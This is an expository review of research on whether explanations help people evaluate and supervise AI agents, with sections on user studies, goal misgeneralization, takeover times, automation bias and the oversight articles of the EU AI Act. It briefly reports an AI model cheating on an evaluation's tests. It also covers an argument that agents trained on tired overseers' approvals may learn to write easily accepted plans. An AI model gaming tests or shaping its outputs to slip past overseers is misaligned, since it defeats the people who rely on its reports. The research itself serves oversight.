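Misplacing the coin in a few test levels can change this, although the scores need careful reading. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later version of the experiment, an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The score is weak evidence of partial success, because an agent that ignores the coin will often run into it by accident. Even so, if just six of 300 test levels had a misplaced coin and the agent had a 41% chance of missing each one, the testers would have about a 96% chance of seeing at least one miss.

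### What an explanation would have to do

Researchers have used four kinds of task to test whether an explanation improves people's judgement of an agent. Participants must predict the agent's next action, identify its goal, pick the better of two agents, or find a flaw that the researchers planted.

Prediction is the easiest to score, but people can predict an agent's behavior correctly while misunderstanding it. Someone who believed that the CoinRun agent was trying to reach the coin would have predicted its route correctly in every training level. They would have been wrong only in a level where the coin and the right-hand end were in different directions.

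The result also depends on what the comparison group gets. *CausalXRL* (2026) describes a study in which experts choose which of eight plans an agent will follow in a strategy game. The control group can look back at earlier states of the game, while the other group sees a causal model of the present situation but cannot look back. This design tests whether an explanation can replace watching the agent, so it could understate the value of an explanation that works best alongside watching.

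Many researchers who propose explanation methods never test them on people. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explaining agents, only 16 of which included a user study.

### Predicting the next action

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson and colleagues studied 124 people in two-hour laboratory sessions at Oregon State University. They excluded computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. The agent controlled a tank in a simple strategy game and attacked one of four quarters of the map at each of 14 decision points. Participants predicted which quarter the agent would attack, then saw what it did. One group got no explanation. The others saw saliency maps, bars showing the expected reward of each type (reward decomposition), or both.

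Because participants made each prediction before they saw the explanation of that decision, they had to apply what they had learned from earlier ones. An evaluator needs the same skill, since the agent will meet new situations after release. No group became more accurate over the 14 decisions, and no kind of explanation helped consistently:

- On four decisions, at least 75% of the people without explanations were right, so there was little left to explain.
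- On some decisions that ran against intuition, such as attacking an enemy elsewhere instead of saving a friend, no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing.
- On three decisions, the people with both kinds of explanation did worst and those with none did best.

That last result looks like overload. On every decision, seeing both explanations added more time than the sum of what each added alone. The group that saw both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. One participant without explanations correctly predicted an attack on the enemy with the lowest health, while some of those with both explanations tried to weigh everything they had seen.

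At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and Anderson and colleagues scored the answers for four basic concepts. The group that received both explanations scored significantly higher than the group that received none (*p* = 0.005, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 200 studies). Neither explanation alone produced a significant improvement. People can evidently get better at describing how an agent makes decisions without getting better at predicting what it will do, at least after 14 examples.

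Explanations can also differ in how much they help with prediction. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), participants answered more prediction questions correctly with a new kind of explanation than with a baseline kind. Each participant used both, in separate trials. The baseline covered each agent separately, while the new kind included how the agents depended on each other and distinguished certain from uncertain conditions. This result is a reason to prefer the new kind to the baseline, but it doesn't show how either compares with no explanation.

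Qian and colleagues tested whether people could read a decision tree copied from a network that plays Ms. Pac-Man. Fifty participants answered four questions about which action the tree would choose in a given state. These questions measure whether a person can follow if-then rules, but not whether they can predict the original network where the tree disagrees with it. The study also had no comparison group without the tree.

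The questions give features values in the thousands, up to about 24,500, but feature values in the paper's worked examples for the same network run from 0 to about 13. The questions therefore may not fit the published tree. Even if they do, the tree's features are unnamed, so a participant could follow every branch without knowing whether the agent was fleeing a ghost.

### Identifying what the agent values

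Explanations have had their best results when people had to work out what an agent values, a task closer to the CoinRun problem. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon and colleagues trained several agents with different priorities in a simulated highway and in Pac-Man. One driving agent, for example, earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping to the right-hand lane. For each pair of rewards, participants judged which one the agent prioritized, or whether it was indifferent between them.

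The researchers recruited 164 people online for each environment and kept 127 for the highway and 159 for Pac-Man after screening. Participants saw moments that the HIGHLIGHTS algorithm had selected as important or moments drawn at random, with or without reward bars. The groups with reward bars ranked the agent's priorities more accurately in both environments, even though they saw less of its behaviour because they were shown still images instead of video clips. Without reward bars, HIGHLIGHTS improved accuracy in Pac-Man but not on the highway. Adding it to reward bars made no significant difference overall.

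Combining HIGHLIGHTS with reward bars seemed to help when two priorities were close. For the agent that put speed slightly ahead of changing lanes, the success rates were 55% with HIGHLIGHTS and reward bars, 44% with bars on random moments, 26% with HIGHLIGHTS alone and 18% with neither. For the Pac-Man agent that slightly preferred ghosts to ordinary pills, even the best group identified the preference only 31% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among three answers.

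The task suited reward bars unusually well, as Septon and colleagues acknowledge. Participants had to rank labelled rewards, and the bars showed those same rewards with a size for each. In Pac-Man, the researchers also based the correct rankings partly on the agents' Q-values, the numbers from which the bars are drawn. A person who read the bars properly was therefore likely to match the researchers' rankings. The result is good evidence that untrained people can read reward bars, but weaker evidence that the bars would reveal a goal nobody had labelled. The CoinRun reward had only one part, the coin, so a chart for that agent would have had a single bar labelled "coin" however the agent behaved.

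Saliency maps have done worse. *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) paired them with HIGHLIGHTS summaries. According to Septon and colleagues, some of whom also worked on that study, the summaries were more useful than in the later experiments, but the maps added little to people's understanding. One possible reason is that participants had to read the maps while a video was playing. Another is that a map marks what affected a decision without showing how.

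Towers and colleagues set a harder task. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, each rewarded for something different: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, staying alive, or losing a life quickly. They then showed 100 people recruited online a moment of play with one of four kinds of explanation and asked which goal the agent was pursuing. Each person answered four questions for each kind.

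| Explanation | Goal identified correctly | Average rating of own understanding (1 to 5) | Correct when "very confident" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 3.56 | 60.3% |
| Forecast of the next 40 rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 | 35.5% |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 | 20.8% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 | 24.4% |

Random guessing would identify an agent's goal 25% of the time. Participants shown the reward forecast did better than this mainly because of one agent, which was trained to lose a life. It was the only agent that received negative rewards, so they could recognize it by the minus sign, and they identified it 50.5% of the time. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals.

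*Explain Your Move* (2019), which introduced that kind of saliency map, reports, partly from human studies in chess, that people find it more interpretable than earlier kinds. Both findings could be right, because a map can explain a single move more clearly than earlier maps and still show nothing about what the agent is working towards.

The most successful explanation was a recording of the agent playing. It helped people identify goals, but an evaluator could get much the same help by watching more play. Towers and colleagues had no group without explanations, so they couldn't measure how much any method added to the picture of the game alone. Members of the team had developed all of the four methods except the saliency map. The team reports that some participants found the task or the explanations confusing, which may have lowered all the scores.

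### Finding a flaw

An evaluator mainly wants to know what is wrong with the agent. Anderson and colleagues found a real example by accident. Their tank predicted heavy penalties for harming friendly units even when it was about to attack an enemy, although it never seemed to attack a friendly unit unless it had no other choice. It had learned its estimates while exploring, when random actions sometimes hit friendly units, and the estimates still included that risk after exploration stopped. Eight participants noticed the problem, all of whom had seen reward bars.

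A test score would probably not have revealed this error, since the tank's actions looked sensible. The comparison is uneven, though, because people without the bars could not see the estimates that contained the error. Roughly seven in eight of those who saw the bars did not mention it.

*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) reports a study in which non-experts had to identify which of two agents playing Space Invaders was flawed, as if the agents were about to be deployed. The explanations were game images altered just enough to change the agent's action. Participants identified the flawed agent more often with these images than with no explanation.

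*GANterfactual-RL* (2023) includes an agent that cannot see its own laser cannon. A program altered images to make each agent choose the opposite action. It sometimes moved the cannon for a normal agent but left it in place for the flawed one. By comparing several images, a person can work out that the cannon's position doesn't affect what the flawed agent does. The method suits this kind of flaw because the agent is ignoring something visible in the images.

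A similar idea did not help when people also had to correct the agent's behaviour. *ACTER* (2024) compared an explanation that identified the actions responsible for an agent's failure with one that also showed alternative actions that would have changed the outcome. Non-experts who saw the alternatives were no better at identifying and correcting failures. Both groups received an explanation, so the study doesn't show whether explanations help at all, but it is evidence against assuming that a more informative explanation must help more.

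### Satisfaction and confidence

Asking people whether an explanation was useful can miss differences that these tasks reveal. In Septon and colleagues' highway study, reward bars improved accuracy but made no difference to confidence or satisfaction. In Pac-Man, the three groups given an explanation had average ratings between 5.34 and 5.39, compared with 4.93 for the group that saw only random clips. These ratings did not reflect the main finding, which was the advantage of reward bars over HIGHLIGHTS videos.

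Towers and colleagues found a wider gap. People thought they understood the sentence describing the next action almost as well as the video, but with it they identified the right goal only slightly more often than by guessing. Their "very confident" answers based on that sentence were right less often than their "unconfident" ones, though only 48 answers were "very confident". People thought they understood the reward forecast least, but it ranked second for accuracy. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy with the video, where 31.2% of "unconfident" answers and 60.3% of "very confident" answers were right.

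Qian and colleagues also asked participants how much they trusted the Ms. Pac-Man tree, from "very low" to "very high". These ratings may reflect how easy the rules were to understand. They would be a poor reason to release the agent, because bad rules can also be easy to understand. The danger is that an evaluator feels well informed after seeing an explanation and orders fewer tests.

### What wider testing achieves

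By changing the game CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found out what their agent had learned. The agent had two networks, one that chose actions and another, called the critic, that estimated future reward. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. In heat maps of what affected the estimate, the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, but the researchers could not tell from the maps alone whether the coin had a small effect.

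They then made the wall permeable. The agent ran through it in all 114 cases, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The policy had learned to go right regardless of the value the critic had learned to assign to the wall. An explanation based on the critic would have correctly shown that the coin was unimportant but misidentified the agent's goal. Explanations based on value estimates carry this risk whenever a separate network chooses the actions.

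Testing an agent with the right variation can expose a mistaken goal, and training it with that variation can prevent one without anyone having to understand the network. When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent became much better at pursuing the coin, and more variation helped further. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent then coped with coins anywhere.

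A little variation in training is not always enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in a maze. It kept relying on the cheese's usual location until they varied that location across quite a large part of the maze.

Testers also have to think of the feature to vary. The 100,000 CoinRun levels differed in many ways, but the coin was always at the end. An explanation can suggest a test, and Atrey and colleagues recommended using saliency maps this way. For example, if a heat map highlights the end wall, testers have a good reason to try a level with the coin somewhere else. Sometimes testers can choose a test without an explanation. One agent trained to reach a yellow line had never had to choose between colour and shape, so the researchers offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

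People therefore do not always need explanations to evaluate an agent. There is evidence that explanations can show untrained people which labelled rewards an agent favours, and sometimes which parts of the scene it ignores. The evidence that they help people predict an agent's actions is mixed, and saliency maps have done poorly at revealing its goals.

All of this evidence comes from small studies in games or simple simulations, mostly with lay people who had minutes or hours to learn about the agent. Retzlaff and colleagues assign evaluation to machine-learning specialists and experts in the field where the agent will be used, who might spend weeks on it. A forester who saw reward bars for the soft ground and the track might notice something that a Pac-Man player could not. A study could test this by giving foresters a robot with a planted fault and showing the reward bars to only half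 of them. Both groups would have the same hours of trials and the same power to order more.

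## Deployment: whether a person can supervise a running agent

A forester who is testing the robot can ask for another week of trials. Once the robot is at work, its supervisor may have a few seconds before it tips over. To prevent the accident, the supervisor has to do four things in order:

1. Notice that something is going wrong.
2. Understand what the robot is doing and what will follow.
3. Decide whether to step in.
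4. Act while there is still time.

Failing at any one of the four steps lets the accident happen, so small failure rates compound. If a supervisor succeeds at each step 91.5% of the time, and the steps are independent, they succeed at all four only about 70% of the time (0.915⁴).

Much of the evidence on these steps comes from cars that drive themselves for part of a journey. Their software might not use reinforcement learning, but the driver has the same job as anyone supervising an agent that usually needs no help.

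### Noticing

Psychologists have studied vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something rare, since Mackworth's research on radar operators in the 1940s. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) reviews how vigilance applies to drivers who must watch the road while the car steers. Performance on vigilance tasks falls mostly in the first 15 minutes, then levels off over the next 30 to 90. It is more likely to fall when the task demands little and the events are rare. One car in the review needed its driver to do something only every 150 to 250 miles, or about every two and a half to four hours at 60 miles an hour.

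The experiments don't reproduce real driving conditions. Eighteen of the 20 papers that McWilliams and Ward list used simulators, the longest drive lasted an hour, and one study staged 15 critical events in 40 minutes. Real drivers wait far longer between events, so their attention may lapse more. But they also have more to lose than someone in a simulator, which may keep them alert.

An agent becomes harder to supervise as it improves, because its failures become rarer. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* lists rare critical events among the causes of lost vigilance, along with displays that are hard to use. A designer can make the display easier to use even if failures remain rare.

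### Understanding

An operator who notices something odd needs to work out what the agent is about to do. In their review for air-traffic control, Theis and colleagues found that developers need information about a model's internal operations, while end-users need information about its results or behaviour. A forester beside the robot is an end-user, so a message that the robot is about to cross soft ground is more useful than a map of which pixels affected its choice.

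Agents built on language models have the opposite problem: they produce too much information. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, write that a conscientious overseer would have to follow the agent's written reasoning, its plans, the tools it picks and the instructions it passes to them, which all arrive faster than a person can review them. In one study they cite, experienced programmers took shortcuts, treating the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests. But passing a test may be weak evidence, as GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's evaluation shows.

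### Deciding whether to step in

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, says it leads people either to miss problems because the system gave no alert or to follow its advice against the evidence in front of them. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system correct at three times the true rate. Studies have found the bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the system.

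People also override advice that they should have followed. American judges who receive a computer's risk score often detain defendants whose scores favored release, and they tend to be harsher with Black defendants than with white defendants who have the same score. To correct for automation bias, a supervisor therefore has to disagree in the right cases, not just more often, and Green finds that people are generally bad at picking those cases.

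### Acting in time

When an automated car needs its driver to take control, it usually issues an audible or visual takeover request. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) measures takeover time from that request to the driver's first deliberate use of the steering wheel or brake. Across 520 cases in earlier research, the mean was 2.72 seconds, but the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 108 km/h, a car travels 82 metres in 2.72 seconds and almost 600 metres in 19.79 seconds. The distribution has a long tail of slow drivers, so a system that allows only the average takeover time gives many drivers too little time.

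Drivers need time to regain control of an automated car after they start to take over. In 540 takeovers reported in *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* (2022), drivers took a mean of 3.12 seconds to press the takeover button and another 3.89 seconds to regain control. The slowest took 21.2 seconds to regain control after pressing the button. Drivers also differ in ability. *Highly automated driving* (2025) found that working memory was the best predictor of who would avoid a collision, ahead of driving experience.

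Some real cars allow much less time than this. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) tested two cars in situations where their steering reached its limits. On average, one requested a takeover 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. A driver who relied on the request could hardly have responded. These tests covered only a few difficult scenarios, but they show that a system can be designed to rely on a human fallback even when no ordinary person could take over in time.

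All these times are measured from a request. When an agent does not detect its own failure, it sends no request, and the supervisor has to notice the failure before responding.

### An illustration with 10,000 actions

In an invented example, an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. Its supervisor catches 70% of the harmful actions and wrongly stops 2% of the rest. The supervisor therefore stops 7 harmful actions, misses 3 and makes about 200 needless stops (2% of 9,990). Only about one stop in 30 is justified, even though the supervisor judges 98% of the harmless actions correctly.

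Whether this is worthwhile depends on the costs. Let *p* be the share of actions that are harmful, *d* the share of those that the supervisor catches, and *f* the share of harmless actions that the supervisor stops. If a harmful action costs *H* and a needless stop costs *S*, supervision saves more than it wastes when

$$p\,d\,H > (1-p)\,f\,S$$

Here, *H* must therefore be more than about 28.5 times *S*. If a needless stop loses two minutes of the robot's work, a harmful action must lose nearly an hour of work for supervision to be worthwhile. This excludes the supervisor's wages for the roughly 28 hours needed to check 10,000 actions at ten seconds each. Tipping over an expensive machine is easily harmful enough to meet this threshold, but photographing the wrong tree is not.

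A change in the agent alters the balance even if the supervisor stays equally good:

| Harmful actions in 10,000 | Caught | Missed | Needless stops | Needless stops per harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 30 | 198 | 3 |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 200 | 29 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 200 | 286 |

The last row probably overstates how well the supervisor would do, because someone who sees one harmful action in 10,000 is unlikely to stay as alert as someone who sees a hundred.

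### The case against relying on a supervisor

Sceptics of human supervision can build a strong argument from this evidence. When an agent seldom fails, its supervisor loses attention and practice, and most of the supervisor's stops are mistakes. An agent that fails often gives the supervisor plenty to catch, but an organisation that expects many failures should repair the agent or stop using it.

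Green applies this reasoning to government in a survey of 41 policy documents on human oversight of public-sector algorithms. The documents take three approaches. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, but an official can get round this restriction by approving everything unread. Others rely on officials' discretion to override the machine. The most demanding call for "meaningful" oversight without defining it. Under these policies, overseers are supposed to understand the algorithm, often through explanations, but the studies Green cites found that explanations did not help people use predictions better. Some explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more, and in one study even explanations with no basis in how the algorithm worked had this effect.

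Green also objects that these policies do damage by appearing to work. They reassure the public about a flawed system and shift the blame from the leaders who bought it to the employee who was supposed to catch its errors. In *State v. Loomis*, for instance, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had serious doubts about a risk score used in sentencing, but allowed it as long as judges kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that if a score may only inform decisions that judges would have reached anyway, there is no reason to use it.

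Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, give evidence that the planned human oversight works, and win public approval. People would still be in charge, but they would exercise control before deployment. Most of Green's evidence concerns scores and matches that officials weigh one person at a time. It is closely relevant to an operator's decision to step in, but less relevant to whether the operator would notice a robot heading for a ditch.

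The broadest evidence on people and AI working together is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combines 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It compares them using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

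The result depended heavily on who was better to start with. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
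|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated this analysis for generative AI and found the same pattern in 420 mostly newer papers. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons could test the second result. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

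These results weaken the assumption that adding a person must help, but they don't settle whether supervision is worthwhile. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, and few resembled supervising an agent as it runs. The studies also mostly measured average performance, which can hide the harm a supervisor prevents. In the illustration above, the agent alone makes 10 harmful errors and is right 99.9% of the time. With the supervisor, there are 3 harmful errors and 200 needless stops, so accuracy falls to about 98%. An experiment that measured only accuracy would conclude that the supervisor made performance worse, even though the supervisor prevented 7 of the 10 harmful errors.

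Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that supervising an agent makes a person worse at supervising. They start from Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails. People who approve an agent's requests all day stop reading them, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. If developers then train the agent on those approvals, it may learn to write confident, easily skimmed plans that tired people accept, which would be a form of reward hacking because the approvals are a faulty reward.

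Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper, and the support for its claims is uneven. Decades of research support the claim about loss of practice, while the evidence on language-model agents includes programmers' own accounts and an early study of brain activity in people writing essays. The training loop is a plausible risk, but the paper does not demonstrate it. Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while it runs. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't learn the new task.

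### Oversight that someone designs and measures

None of this shows that oversight must fail. To improve it, Mitchell and colleagues propose that overseers record their own judgement before seeing the agent's, review related actions together, take enforced breaks and regularly do the underlying work without AI. The person who approves an action should not benefit from it.

They also propose planting known errors in the agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them. This could replace the guessed 70% in the illustration with a measured rate, though a precise estimate takes many planted errors. If an overseer catches 14 out of 20, the measured rate is 70%, but the true rate could be from about 46% to 88%. With 140 out of 200, the range narrows to about 63% to 76%. Planted errors should also help the overseer stay vigilant, because they make errors less rare. For the same reason, the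 measured rate may overstate how well the overseer would do without them. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that employers could turn such monitoring into workplace surveillance.

A different reply is that most experiments never gave people a chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback.

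Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI gave explanations. With explanations but no feedback, human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). With both, they tended to do better (*g* = 0.30), though the interval, from −0.18 to 0.48, includes zero. This may explain why the 2024 analysis found no significant effect of explanations overall. None of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so something else about those studies may explain the difference.

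If Berger and colleagues are right, an explanation is useful to a supervisor who has learned when to believe it, but this is hard to learn during deployment. A forester who stops the robot at the edge of soft ground doesn't find out whether it would have tipped over, and so can't tell a needless stop from a necessary one. Practice in a simulator could provide that feedback, and so could deliberately planted errors, if the supervisor is told the result.

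### Agents that ask for help

An agent that calls its supervisor when it is unsure spares that person hours of watching. Researchers have tested this most on people through takeover requests in cars, and the results show that timing is difficult. A late request leaves the driver too little time, but a very early one can look like a false alarm, which the driver may ignore. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest that the car predict how long the particular driver will need in the current situation and add a buffer. They consider the idea promising but say it needs further research.

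Work without a clock is easier to share. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, present a way to decide how much of an agent's finished work a person should review. The agent states its confidence in each result. The system accepts results above a threshold and sends the rest to a reviewer, so its overall success rate is

$$R = c\,a + (1-c)\,a_h$$

where *c* is the share of cases it accepts, *a* is the success rate among those, and *a*ₕ is the reviewer's success rate on the cases sent for review.

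In a hypothetical example, an agent gets 700 of 1,000 cases right. The system accepts the agent's decisions in the 700 cases where it is most confident, and 525 of these are right. A reviewer decides the other 300, of which the agent got 175 right. A reviewer who gets 90% of them right adds 270 correct decisions, for a total of 795, or 79.5%. A reviewer who gets only 175 right, or about 58%, does no better than the agent alone. To reach a target of 76% overall, the reviewer must get at least 235 right, or about 78%. An organisation can compare these rates with how its reviewers actually perform.

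Chatrath and colleagues applied the method to 16 AI systems that checked patients' records against medical standards in 750 cases. Alone, GPT-5.4 was 72.8% accurate and Claude Sonnet 5 was 72.5% accurate. To reach 76%, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of its cases for review, but Sonnet 5 had to send only 29.6% because its confidence was a better guide to its errors. Across the 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well a system ranked its own answers by their likelihood of being correct. The Gemini models reported 100% confidence in up to 73% of cases, which left little basis for ranking their answers.

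The method can use a reviewer's measured success rate, but this test involved no reviewers. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that people would resolve 90% of the cases they received. This is generous, since the cases that reach a reviewer may be the hardest ones. The assumption also kept every system's overall success rate below 90%, because no system was right in as many as 90% of the cases it kept. The percentages of work to review therefore depend on a figure that a hospital would have to measure with its own doctors.

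An agent that is confidently wrong gives its supervisor no signal, so better timing or easier review won't help. The forestry robot's warning light has the same limitation.

### Explaining the agent before the drive

A driver has no time to study an explanation in the seconds before a crash. In *"Trust me on this": Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025) therefore explain the agent beforehand. The "terminator" is a person who may switch the agent off and take control for a fixed time, but incurs a penalty for doing so. If a forester expects to earn 8 points by steering where the robot would earn 5, a takeover is worthwhile if the penalty is 2 points but not if it is 4. To judge this, the forester has to know where the robot does badly.

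The explanation is a short set of recordings. A program tries many sets and trains a simple model on each to predict what the agent will do in situations outside the set. It then chooses the set that produced the most accurate model, on the theory that a person will learn from it too.

Menkes and colleagues tested this on 160 people with a simulated car that drove well in three lanes of a motorway but badly in the leftmost lane. Participants watched five recordings, then chose which of two paused scenes they would take over in, for several pairs of scenes. People who had seen a high-scoring set of recordings chose better than those who had seen a low-scoring set (*p* = 0.02).

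This is direct evidence that the content of an explanation can affect decisions about intervening. It doesn't show that explanations reduce needless takeovers, because nobody took over a moving car, participants had to choose one scene from every pair, and there was no group without recordings. Participants also didn't have to notice when to intervene, since the scenes were already paused at the important moment. Vivid clips can also mislead people. In a pilot, those who saw collisions in a summary tended to link the agent with other scenes of collisions, regardless of its speed or lane changes.

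### Highlighting what the supervisor has missed

An operator of several machines needs to know which one to look at. Klößner, Belo and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent support for Human Oversight*, trained an agent by reinforcement learning to help a person who oversees four delivery drones. The screen shows eight readings for each drone, 32 in all. Highlighting every problem would soon teach the operator to ignore highlights, so the agent has to choose. Its reward at each step is

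$$R = -\sum_i w_i\,\lvert x_i - b_i\rvert \;-\; H n$$

Here *xᵢ* is a reading's true value, *bᵢ* is what the operator believes it to be, *wᵢ* is its importance, *n* is the number of highlights on the screen and *H* is the penalty for each. A rotor reads 1 when working and 0 when not, with an importance of 100, so the penalty for an unnoticed rotor failure is 100 points a step. The penalty for a highlight is 500 points for each step it stays on. Ignoring discounting, showing one for a single step is worthwhile only if it prevents more than five steps of false belief about the rotor.

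The agent can't observe the operator's beliefs, so the researchers simulated them. A model of eye movements predicts which reading the operator looks at next, and the simulation updates the operator's belief about that reading. In one example, a drone's rotor recovered while the wind was dangerously strong. The agent highlighted the rotor, then removed the highlight once the simulated operator had looked at both readings.

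Klößner and colleagues have not yet tested the system on people, and even in simulation it sometimes failed to highlight a critical event. Its success will depend on whether the model of eye movements fits a real operator, who may look at a reading without taking it in. Still, the system addresses the step where supervisors seem weakest, and it doesn't require them to understand any drone's policy.

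### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, legally requires human oversight of high-risk systems. These include systems for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in certain products that need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. The Act leaves cars largely to separate rules on vehicle approval.

The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Those dates had not changed as of early October 2026.

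Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to monitor the system for anomalies, understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse what it produces, and stop it safely. These requirements follow the four steps fairly closely. The oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and its context. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

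The Act sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch or how quickly they must respond. Mitchell and colleagues complain that such rules give little indication of whether people can realistically meet them. The duty concerning automation bias is an example, since awareness of the bias doesn't reliably remove it. But the word "effectively" gives regulators a basis for challenging inadequate oversight. A provider would struggle to call oversight effective if its system gave a person half a second to take over.

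Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with an exception for some police, migration and border uses. If each catches 70% of false matches and their errors are independent, together they catch 91%. Automation bias makes independence doubtful, because both reviewers see the same high-confidence match.

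Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it properly. The system must come with instructions that state its accuracy, known risks and oversight measures and, "where applicable", describe any features that help to explain its output. The article does not require an explanation of every action, which is less than Retzlaff and colleagues ask for at this stage. A shield with a clear rule and well-documented limits might satisfy much of the article, even if nobody could understand the policy underneath.

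Article 15 of the EU AI Act has a rule for systems that keep learning after release. Their developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and must address any such feedback loop. An agent that learns from its supervisor's approvals could create such a loop if a tired supervisor keeps approving its mistakes. A developer could limit that risk by freezing the policy, or by checking a sample of approvals before the agent trains on them.

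## Where the need for human oversight is strongest and weakest

Article 14 of the AI Act requires oversight that suits the use, but it doesn't say how to compare one use with another. Five questions help:

1. Can a program measure success?
2. Is there a simulator that behaves like the real thing?
3. Can people undo the harm if the agent makes a mistake?
4. Does a person have time to react?
5. Does that person know better than the agent what to do?

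If the answer to the first three questions is yes, the agent needs less human oversight. The last two concern whether a person could help at all. If an agent is dangerous but too fast for anyone to supervise, protection has to come from something other than human oversight.

### Cooling data centres and buildings

From 2016, a system that Google had developed with DeepMind recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres, and managers decided whether to use them. This cut the energy used for cooling by around 40%, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). But the operators told the developers that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial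 control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the replacement, which adjusts the equipment directly.

Every five minutes, neural networks predict how much energy different combinations of settings would use. The system drops low-confidence combinations and any that break a limit on the operators' list. A controller at the data centre then checks the chosen settings against its own limits. Operators no longer approve actions, but they still decide what the system may do and can switch it off at any time, in which case ordinary control rules take over.

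Gasparik and colleagues report savings of 12% at launch and about 30% after nine months, measured against past performance. The system may not have used reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as reinforcement learning because no public primary source rules out predictive control, in which a program plans ahead with a model of the plant.

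Better evidence comes from two other sites, a university campus and a building with shops, flats and a clinic. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that controlled the chillers there, using an algorithm the researchers call similar to the one in Google's data centres. For three months at each site, the agent and the usual controller ran the plant on alternate days. When the researchers compared hours with similar weather and demand, they found that the agent used 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the other building.

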